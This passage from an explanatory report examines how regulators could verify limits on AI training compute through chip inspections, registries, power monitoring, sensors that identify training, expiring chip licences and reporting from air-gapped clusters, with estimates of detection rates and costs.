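Detection may also be slow. Each round of 63 inspections has a 17% chance of exposing the year-long run, and repeating the draw all year raises the chance to 90%. If the operator used 3,820 chips for 30 days instead, one round would have about a 90% chance of exposing the run. Shavit finds that running fewer chips for longer lowers the overall chance of detection by less than 5%.

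A more serious problem is that a snapshot taken early in a run can't prove a violation, because the model is still under the limit and the operator could have stopped there. Only snapshots taken after the run passes the limit can prove one, so Shavit's guarantee applies to runs that reach twice the limit. A verifier who wants the same chance of catching a run by the time it reaches the limit can put half the limit into the formula. In the example, that would take about 1,540 inspections a year.

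Several operators could also each contribute a few chips to one run, so the verifier would have to treat all their chips as a single fleet. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year if there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as in the example. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

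### What a chip registry must supply

The calculation assumes that the verifier samples from a list of every chip. If the operator kept those 314 chips off the list, the verifier could inspect all the others and find nothing.

A chip registry needs to record an identifier for each chip that nobody can change, the owner's name, and a location where an inspector can find the chip. For compute accounting, it also needs the chip's peak speed and the dates it entered and left service, because these determine the month's capacity. Baker and colleagues note that registering individual chips isn't strictly necessary, since owners could declare whole clusters, but it makes verification easier.

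The registry must also be complete. Shavit would start at the factories, because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer in 2023. An international body could count the output of each plant and follow the silicon through cutting, packaging and sale. If any went missing on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would have to report resales and broken chips, and a claim that many chips had been lost or destroyed would trigger an investigation. Random inspections also test the registry, because an operator who has sold a chip without reporting it can't show it to the inspectors.

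Such a system would be incomplete from the start, because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit doubts that governments could locate all of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that, under international agreements, checks on how chips are used apply only to monitored chips, so they cannot rule out training in small, secret data centres.

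### Looking for unregistered chips through the electricity grid

Chips missing from a registry still need power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how much a verifier could learn from data that US electricity companies collect or could collect. The smallest site it considers has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Including servers and cooling, the site would use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes.

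A site like this would stand out if it had its own meter, because a training site's demand hardly changes, whereas most businesses use far more electricity by day than by night. Among measured buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% have a demand that steady. Electricity companies have found comparable loads before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro searched for illegal cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and cut electricity theft by over 80%.

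Chips that share an electricity meter with a much larger customer would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts. The calculation is the same as Shavit's, but it samples buildings instead of chips. Parshall estimates that there are about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 130 such sites. Fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, so the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out around 30,000 inspections a year.

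These estimates assume that every visit to a site finds the chips. They also depend on trustworthy grid data, which a government can expect at home but not from a rival state. The estimates leave out sites that generate their own power.

### Sensors that identify training

For the known chips, sensors could reduce the uncertainty about utilisation. Training and serving use power in different patterns, so a verifier might recognise the type of work without knowing its speed. This is the third version of compute accounting that Baker and colleagues describe, in which an hour counts as explained if its physical signature matches a workload the verifier has confirmed. Four studies from 2026 tested how well sensors can distinguish training from other work, using measurements that ranged from the chip's own counters to a whole facility's electricity meter.

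In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether a GPU was training a model, using readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Its average accuracy was 95.2% when the operator tried to disguise training in ways new to the classifier, but it caught only 43–87% of the hardest cases, which were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

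Even 98.2% leaves many false alarms in a large fleet, because the classifier misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are secretly training. Checking every chip once would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 300 chips doing other work, so three out of four alarms would be false. Rahman and Tajdari also state that their results hold only if hardware protects the counters from tampering.

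A sensor on the power cable does not rely on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the software updates the weights.

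Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised by four methods. They tested each method with a classifier trained on the others, which caught at least 99% of the traces for three methods and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised the fourth to at least 98%. All the data came from one GPU, so the results may not carry over to other hardware.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, but a verifier can't collect examples of every possible violation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to permitted work. The operator first declares that work, here inference and idling, and the verifier records the GPU's current while it runs. The model then flags anything that doesn't match.

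Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained training, disguised or not. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, there would be about 27,000 false alarms a day. A large deployment would need a much lower rate.

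The method depends on the reference recording. An incomplete recording fails obviously. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss hidden training, without raising any alarm on declared work.

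*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes, as a safeguard, giving an inspector temporary access to the code while the operator runs its usual approved workloads. The inspector would take the reference readings at the same time. Later checks would need only the sensors, unless the readings or the workloads changed significantly. But the inspector might struggle to confirm that the code shown was the code actually running.

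Installing probes on every GPU would be a large job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered using a single meter for a whole facility instead. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls in the same rhythm. Their method follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Over a full day, the method detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found.

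Those results come from simulated power data, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real facility with many GPUs. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could also trigger a detection. A facility meter can indicate that a large training run is under way, but not which chips are involved or how many FLOP they have done.

Sensors on individual chips could reduce the amount of computation left unexplained. Suppose that in the worked month they classify 3.3 million of the 6.5 million active chip-hours as training and the rest as serving. At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have done at most 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP of training in those 3.3 million hours. Subtracting the declared run of 4.32 × 10^24 FLOP leaves 7.4 × 10^24 unexplained, which is below the European threshold. Without the sensors, the same assumption about speed left 1.6 × 10^25 unexplained.

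A classification error rate of a few per cent would hardly change that total, but it would make an alarm on any single chip weak evidence. The limit would fail if the operator found a way to disguise training so that the sensors usually missed it, because that training would then be counted as serving.

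## What do expiring licences and metered allowances add?

Offline licensing limits a chip's work in advance, whereas with the methods described so far, a verifier checks the work afterwards. The operator loads a licence, a signed message that lets the chip do a set amount of computing. When the chip has used up that amount, it stops until the operator loads another licence.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned this idea into a design simple enough to install on existing chips as a firmware update. Each licence contains a number of clock cycles, the identifier of one chip and a serial number. A regulator signs it with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The process has five steps:

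1. Secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's permanent memory. The licence must name this chip, have a higher serial number than any the chip has used before, and carry a valid signature.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip does no computing and requests one.
4. If there is one, the chip records its serial number in protected memory, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
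5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's sample licence is for 10^15 cycles. An H100 at its maximum clock speed would use that up in 6.3 days and could do at most 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP of 16-bit matrix work in that time.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version about six months. The firmware would not have to recognise different kinds of work, unlike the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA put into some of its chips in 2021. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but they do not show how much protected memory it has to spare.

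Without that memory, an operator could restore ordinary memory to an earlier state and use the same licence again. Petrie's preferred defence is a counter made of tiny fuses, which cannot be restored once the chip has blown them. If the chip has no suitable memory, it can generate a random number each time it needs permission, and the regulator can sign a reply that works only for that number.

### Off-switches spread over the chip

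Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds the same exchange into the thousands of small security blocks described earlier as a possible place for a meter. When the power comes on, each block has an allowance of zero, generates its own random number and waits for a signed licence.

Every block controls a small but necessary piece of ordinary circuitry, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. When that piece stops, the chip's results become useless. An attacker who tampered with a block would risk damaging the circuits around it. The blocks contain only a public key, fixed in the circuit, so they hold no secret to extract.

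Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in one chip, in case someone breaks one of the cryptographic methods. In one kind, which uses no cryptography, the factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence must supply 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret and would still have to guess about 25 bits each time. At one guess a second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

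Both designs stop a chip by withholding permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

### FLOP caps

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt training above an agreed amount of compute. One is a tamper-proof FLOP cap, in which circuits in the chip, or a sealed module attached to it, would count operations and shut the chip down at a fixed total. An international body would set the total, certify the hardware, and approve firmware updates so that none weakened the cap.

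A cap on each chip does not limit the total computation that goes into a model. If every chip stops at 10^21 FLOP, 10,000 chips can still put 10^25 FLOP into one model, and an operator with 20,000 chips can do the same using half of each chip's allowance. To limit the total, the hardware would have to apply the cap to the combined computation of all the chips that contributed to the model, as Petrie and Aarne's distributed count would allow. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the necessary hardware to take several years of research.

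### What a licence proves about past work

Suppose a regulator wants to let 10,000 H100s work normally for 30 days. At the effective speed in the 58-day example, each chip needs an allowance of about 10^21 FLOP, or 10^25 for the cluster. The licences therefore also permit a training run at the European threshold. They do not show whether the chips trained a model or served one, and a renewal would allow another 10^25 FLOP the next month.

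The guaranteed limit is looser still, because Petrie's licence counts cycles, not FLOP:

| Allowance per chip | Running time at maximum clock speed | Most that 10,000 chips could do in 16-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^15 cycles | 6.3 days | 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1.85 × 10^15 cycles | 11.7 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4.7 × 10^15 cycles | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

To be sure the cluster stayed below the threshold for the month, the regulator could allow each chip at most 1.85 × 10^15 cycles. An honest operator running the chips around the clock would use up this allowance in 12 days, after about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator could not rule out that the chips had used 8-bit numbers, it would have to halve the allowance.

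A verifier learns nothing new about a registered chip from the allowance in the last row, since no chip can run for more than 30 days in a month. A licence is useful as evidence of past computing only when it permits less than the chip could physically have done.

While a periodic report is overdue, the possible total grows every day. With licences, if the meter and the halting mechanism work, the total cannot exceed the allowances the regulator has issued, even if the operator never sends another message. The regulator can calculate this limit from its own records.

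Licences also help with chips missing from the registry. A chip built to need a licence cannot run for long in a secret data centre unless someone applies for a licence for it. Licences would not affect chips sold without the mechanism.

Petrie suggests that later security blocks might accept licences valid only for particular model weights or approved workloads. Such a licence would restrict what the chip computes as well as how much. The chip would have to identify the weights even if the operator disguised them, and how to do that is still an open problem.

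### Time or work, and how much of it

A licence for a set amount of computation suits a rule about FLOP, but the operator can stockpile it. If each of the 10,000 chips had twelve unused 30-day licences, the cluster could do about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator require an attestation report showing that a chip has used its old licences before it receives more. Licences tied to a random number are harder to hoard, because a chip accepts only a licence that matches its current number.

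A time-based licence expires even if the chip sits idle. It needs a clock that the operator cannot stop, and the chip can run at full capacity until the licence expires. A regulator could combine a time limit with a metered allowance, so that the licence ended on a fixed date or when the chip had used its allowance, whichever came first.

The length of a licence determines how much computing remains possible after the regulator decides to stop it. For 10,000 chips at the usual assumed speed, with each chip starting on a full licence, the figures are:

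| Licence length | Possible work after the last renewal | Licences per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1,826 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 261 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 61 |

Short licences give the regulator tighter control but mean more work for everyone, and the hardware may not support them. Petrie expects a current chip to have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence uses one, a chip would run out well before completing five years of daily licences.

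Restarts use up licences too, because a chip in Petrie's firmware design loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If each of the 466 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training had cut the power to all the chips, each chip would have needed hundreds of extra licences in under two months. To keep its allowance through a power cut, a chip would need memory that it can rewrite but the operator cannot.

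O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large the allowance should be. For the embedded off-switches, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give an operator time to restore a broken connection or carry the messages by hand.

### Making renewal depend on evidence

Licences could be more useful for verification if they were used to enforce the other methods. An operator who withholds a log or turns away an inspector leaves the verifier with a gap in the evidence. If renewal requires that evidence, the operator also loses the use of the chips.

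Suppose the 30-day licences expire at the end of the month, and the operator must submit the month's meter reports and workload records by day 25. If the reports and records agree, the regulator signs the next set of licences. If one chip's report is missing, the regulator withholds that chip's licence. If the records leave a large amount of the total metered computation unexplained, the regulator could issue seven-day licences during the investigation, which would limit further computation by the 10,000 chips to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a week at the assumed speed.

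Petrie would also stop renewals for any chip that an inspector could not find. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect most renewals to be automatic, but a renewal would be refused if, for example, the chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned organisation.

The evidence can still be wrong. If the operator's meter reads too low or its training transcript is false, the regulator will renew the licence of a cluster that has broken the rule. If the verifier overestimates the chips' speed, compute accounting can raise a false alarm, which under a licensing scheme could shut down an honest operator's cluster.

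### Who signs, and how many must agree

Petrie argues that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because the bad publicity from refusing a customer would give them a conflict of interest. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had signed.

In the firmware design, however, the chipmaker keeps a good deal of power because it signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. An employee who inserted a back door, or a thief with the chipmaker's signing key, could produce a version that ignored licences. Fixing the regulator's key in the circuit, as in the embedded off-switches, prevents this kind of attack but makes a stolen key much harder to replace. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

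Theft of the regulator's key would be just as serious, since the thief could sign unlimited licences. Petrie therefore suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. In a group of nine, the options would include:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

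Requiring more signatures protects against theft and careless approval, but it makes a shutdown easier to cause. If all nine must sign, any one of them can stop every chip by not signing. Ansari mentions proposals under which several countries would have to agree before anyone could disable a chip. With an expiring licence, a single country's signature would then have to be enough to keep the chips running, so a thief would need only one key to do the same.

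Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four levels of readiness. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one of the parties does not respond.

### The case for licences

Export control is the most immediate use. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A smuggled or stolen chip that needed licences would stop working within days or weeks unless its new owner deceived the regulator. Petrie adds that chipmakers might gain permission to sell to customers whom export rules now exclude.

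A licence tied to a chip is less useful when the chip stays in its approved location but the customer uses it from another country. US lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies renting NVIDIA chips in Singapore or Malaysia over the internet. To prevent this, the regulator would have to find out who the customers were, and could then refuse to renew the data centre's licences.

Licences could also support a treaty. Baker and colleagues describe "compliance-locked" chips and expect that once such chips were standard, data centres outside the agreement would soon become useless. Governments would first have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters. A treaty might also call for a sudden halt, for example if a developer found that a common training method produced dangerous systems. Regulators could then stop renewing licences everywhere, and the length of the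 licences would determine how quickly the halt took effect.

### Objections to remote disabling

Ansari considers the main objection political. Whoever can withhold licences has power over every country that depends on the chips, and many governments would find that unacceptable. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a regulator with too much information and control could obstruct legitimate business or restrict personal freedom. The usual reply is to share the decision among several countries, but this would satisfy a government only if its rivals could not block renewal by themselves. By the arithmetic above, renewal would then have to require fairly few signatures, which weakens protection against theft.

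Chips could also stop by mistake. If the authority lost every copy of its signing key, every chip that depended on it would become permanently unusable once its allowance ran out. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places. A design flaw in the security blocks could also halt legitimate work. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage this risk as they do for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip.

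A softer penalty would make mistakes less harmful. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a GPU without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its performance. The operator could still save files and look for the fault. At that rate, 10,000 chips would do about 10^23 FLOP a month and take more than eight years to reach 10^25. The fallback would be too generous for a very large fleet, since a million chips at 1% could do 10^25 FLOP in a month.

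Chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist these controls. Chinese officials have warned NVIDIA against tracking features and possible back doors, and foreign customers may avoid a chip that another government can switch off. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected even to milder proposed rules on location tracking, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the rules, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

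Chip licences also have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences that unlock extra features on Xeon processors. Intel uses it to earn money from willing buyers, so it provides little evidence of how well a lock would hold against a hostile operator.

### What lawmakers and chipmakers had adopted by December 2026

In early December 2026, expiring compute licences for AI chips were still a proposal. The measures closest to them dealt with where chips were and who could buy them.

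The location-tracking rules that the industry opposed are part of the Chip Security Act, which was under consideration in November for inclusion in the annual US defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion within a year of the Act becoming law, but the quoted text does not require the mechanism to stop a diverted chip from working. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so a chip could comply without any new circuitry. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an operator warned of an audit could move evidence before the auditors arrived.

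On 30 November, NVIDIA announced a location-check requirement of its own. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming chips' identity and location. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the service had been largely optional. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*, NVIDIA expects it to help customers during US Commerce Department audits. The announced requirement does not include a compute allowance or an automatic shutdown.

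Two other developments are described in similar terms but work differently. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies in restricted countries. That licence is a legal permit for a sale, and the chip does not check it. In September, NVIDIA also introduced a hardware "kill switch" called Sentry. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes a system that quarantines AI agents when they cross security boundaries. It does not limit how much computing a chip's owner can do.

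## How can offline and air-gapped clusters report their computing?

A regulator can license a chip that has no internet connection by having someone carry the licence to the site. But evidence of what the chip then computed has to leave a site that the owner has sealed to keep information from getting out.

An air-gapped cluster has no network connection to the outside. Operators use air gaps to protect model weights, user data and state secrets. Under an international agreement, they would have another reason to use them. Baker and colleagues point out that offline monitoring devices can't easily send data to the verifier, and that the verifier can't easily message many of them at once, an ability that might help with sabotage. The verifier may want an air gap too, because the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for hashing a data centre's traffic is useful only if results cannot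 leave by another route. They therefore require the chips to have no other link to the outside.

Ordinary attestation needs a connection to deliver the verifier's challenge, return the report promptly, and check online services for revoked certificates and reference values. But according to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA already supports attestation checks inside an air gap. The operator's machines can then check one another, although their local copy of the revocation list will not include certificates that NVIDIA revoked after the copy was made. The outside verifier also still receives nothing.

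### Keeping the record on site

The simplest solution is to keep the evidence on the chip until someone comes to read it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit suggests this for air-gapped data centres. The hashes of the weight snapshots would stay in memory that only the chip's firmware can write to.

The memory can be small. A chip that takes a snapshot every ten days takes about nine in 90 days, and storing a 32-byte hash of each requires 288 bytes. But the few spare fuse bits on current chips would probably not be enough, since even one hash takes 256 bits.

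A counter needs less space than a list of hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip could securely store the number of workload certificates it has issued or started. The verifier sends a nonce, receives the signed count, and compares it with the certificates that the operator hands over. If the chip reports 412 and the operator produces 411, one certificate is missing, but the count does not reveal which workload it covered. Alternatively, the chip could keep the certificates in ordinary memory and prove that it never lost power, but one power cut could erase months of records.

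Detailed logs have to go on ordinary disks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes of logs a second. At that rate, one chip would produce about 78 gigabytes in 90 days, and 10,000 chips would produce about 780 terabytes. They suggest that regulators could receive the full logs after a set delay, when developers would worry less about leaking their newest methods.

Over several months, some disks will fail. If a failure destroys part of the log, the log head on the chip would show that the log was incomplete, but the verifier could not tell whether the loss was accidental or deliberate. The chip's meter would still hold the total compute, but the evidence of which workload ran would be lost. Keeping two copies of the log on separate machines would reduce this risk.

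Disks can also fill up. If the chip then overwrote its oldest entries, an operator could erase an incriminating entry by generating many new ones. Stopping the chip until someone adds storage would be safer for the verifier, but a full disk would then cause an outage.

### Carrying reports by hand

The periodic reports are much smaller than the logs. If each takes up 1 kilobyte and each chip makes one a day, 10,000 chips produce 900 megabytes in 90 days, which fits on a memory stick. The exchange could work like this:

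1. The verifier sends the site a challenge of 64 hexadecimal digits. Staff can type it in by hand, so no outside storage device has to enter the cluster.
2. A computer inside the site passes the challenge to every chip. Each chip signs a report with the challenge, its meter reading and its log head.
3. The operator checks that the reports contain nothing else and copies them to a new drive, along with the daily reports since the last delivery.
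4. A courier takes the drive to the verifier, who checks the signatures and compares the readings with the previous ones.

Software companies already use similar exchanges. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes how customers license one of its products on a system without internet access. The system produces a usage report file, which someone moves to a connected machine. That machine submits the report to F5 and receives a licence file, which someone moves back to the system. Chip licences could use the same route. Petrie suggests that owners of air-gapped chips could collect the chips' identifiers and apply by email or through a web portal. F5's procedure shows that the logistics are manageable, but it offers little evidence of how reliable such reports would be if the operator were hostile.

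### One-way links

A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction. For example, an optical fibre can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The direction determines what the link can do for verification:

| Direction | Can carry | Cannot carry | Main risk to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inward | Licences, challenges, signed timestamps | Reports | Harmful commands or code |
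| Outward | Reports, log heads | Challenges, requests to resend a report | Leaked secrets |

It is therefore easier for a site to keep its work secret when it lets licences in than when it lets logs out. An inward link can keep the chips running for years, but the verifier learns nothing from it about their work. With an outward link, the verifier receives the evidence but cannot ask for a lost report again. The operator could send each report several times, and the verifier could use the report numbers to identify any that were still missing. Installing one link in each direction would let the verifier send challenges again, but the site would no longer have an air gap.

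Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway with an outward link that an operator might accept. The link carries only hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of every bit, and another device sends the hashes on at controlled times so that their timing cannot carry a hidden message. The same kind of link could carry log heads and meter readings. They have not tested the design, but they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They leave the problem of hidden messages sent into the data centre to later work.

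### Reading the log during an inspection

An inspector beside the chip can send a challenge and receive the answer within seconds, so live attestation becomes possible again. The inspector can also look for physical tampering, which nobody could detect from a file delivered by courier. An operator who refuses to let inspectors in could send the chips to a neutral site instead. Shavit notes that AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and that the operator can take out the storage before shipping them.

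*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could start immediately but depend on access to data centres. Access may be hardest to get at the most secret sites. Inspections also take labour. Reading a random sample of chips may be enough to find a forbidden run, but adding up a cluster's total compute requires a reading from every chip. A courier could deliver reports from all the chips, and inspectors could check a sample.

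### Why a chip cannot wait for each acknowledgement

In Shavit's alternative, a chip stops after each snapshot until a trusted server acknowledges it, which requires a network connection. The verifier then has the record almost at once, so the operator cannot later withhold it or restore an earlier version.

This design would nearly halt training on an air-gapped cluster. If each of 10,000 chips takes a snapshot every ten days, the cluster takes 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. The other chips would have to wait for each acknowledgement, which could take a courier two days to bring back.

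Baker and colleagues describe a looser rule, in which a chip periodically shares its certificates and loses some functions only if no receipt arrives in time. If the limit were 30 days, a courier could deliver the receipts without interrupting the work. The verifier would also know that no chip could run at full capacity for more than 30 days after its last acknowledged record.

### Old reports and drifting clocks

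As in ordinary attestation, a newly signed report can contain an old reading. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a guide from the internet standards body, shows how to calculate the greatest possible age:

maximum age of reading = (report checked − challenge sent) + (report signed − reading taken)

The verifier can use its own clock to time the round trip from sending a challenge to receiving the signed report, but it has to trust the chip for the time between taking the reading and signing it. Online, the round trip may take a few seconds. If a courier takes five days each way, it takes at least ten days, so a reading taken an hour before signing could be ten days and an hour old. The operator could answer the challenge as soon as it arrives and train while the courier travels back. The next report would include that work, because the meter keeps counting, but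 the verifier would learn of it one reporting interval later.

A link that only carries data out of the cluster cannot deliver a challenge, so the verifier needs another way to recognise an old report. *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) replaces the challenge with signed timestamps from a trusted server. The machine includes a timestamp in its evidence, and the verifier can check it later without having requested it. An earlier draft (Fuchs, 2017) lists "diode-like" links and machines that cannot always reach the internet among the uses.

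The timestamps still have to enter the site. Suppose a courier brings one on day 0 and collects the log on day 90. Entries chained after the timestamp must have been written between those days, but their exact dates within that period depend on the chip's own clock.

Ordinary clock drift would cause little trouble, since an error of 20 parts per million adds up to about two and a half minutes over 90 days. A clock that the operator could deliberately slow would be more serious, because reports would fall due late. The verifier can detect this by comparing the chip's time with its own whenever a report arrives, allowing for ordinary drift.

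A long delay also gives the operator time to extract a chip's signing key and rewrite the log before anyone outside has seen it. To prevent this, the site could combine all 10,000 log heads into a single 32-byte hash each day and send it to the verifier. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the work, and staff could read it over the phone. If the operator later changed the logs, they would no longer match the hash that the verifier already had.

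Standards for this kind of evidence are unfinished. The draft by Fuchs and colleagues expired in January 2023. *Epoch Markers*, an IETF draft from July 2026, draws on earlier timestamp services to define a shared marker for a period of time, which could serve a similar purpose.

### Missing reports

Some reports will be missing for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Using figures from Meta's Llama 3 training, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about 430 failures in 90 days. Not every failure destroys a chip, but if each one did so just before the report was due, the lost readings could hide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the effective speed in the 58-day example.

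Chips can reduce this loss by making reports more often than the courier collects them. If each chip sent a signed report to an on-site computer every day, each failure would lose at most one day's reading. The same 430 failures could then hide only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

An operator could still withhold a report and claim that the chip had failed. The verifier could demand the broken chip, and Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. For secure enclosures, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any chip that stops sending it. In an air-gapped cluster, the site's computer would have to record those signals for later collection.

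If the report for the whole cluster does not arrive, the verifier must decide how long to wait before acting, because 10,000 chips could perform another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in each extra week.

### The cost of a 90-day delay

The amount of work an operator can do before the verifier learns of it is:

unreported work = number of chips × effective speed × (reporting interval + delivery time)

With 10,000 chips, the usual assumed speed and a 90-day interval, this gives:

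10,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the European threshold, even before adding delivery time. A run of 10^25 FLOP would finish on day 29, leaving the operator two months to use the model or move it elsewhere. Shavit warns that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights without detection. The late report could still help prove the violation, so a 90-day interval may be adequate for a rule requiring developers to declare their compute once a year, but it is too long for a rule meant to stop a run before it finishes.

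To learn of a run by the time it reaches a threshold, the verifier needs the reporting interval and delivery time together to be no longer than:

| Chips | Threshold of 10^24 FLOP | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

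A cluster with ten times as many chips must report ten times as often, unless the threshold also rises tenfold. These figures use the assumed effective speed. If the chips might run at their 16-bit peak, the times fall to about 40% of those shown, so the 29 days for 10,000 chips become 12.

Staggered readings help somewhat. Suppose inspectors visit every week and read a different thirteenth of the 10,000 chips each time, covering every chip once in 91 days. Just before a visit, the chips have gone unread for an average of 49 days, and the most work that can go unreported falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach that amount, the operator would have to build up the run gradually, adding each group of chips just after the inspectors had read it.

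An offline cluster of 1,000 chips can report by courier every few months if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the same threshold leaves less than three days to record, deliver and check the report. The operator would probably have to accept either a permanent outward link or licences with allowances small enough to run out before the chips could reach the threshold.

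## How can workload logs be checked without exposing a developer's secrets?

A log that lets a verifier reconstruct what a cluster did could also help a rival copy the work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance may also make it less secure. Petrie and colleagues add that very open inspections could speed up technology transfer between rivals and so worsen the race an agreement was meant to slow.

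### What each record reveals

The table ranks the records from the least revealing to the most:

| Record | What a rival could learn from it |
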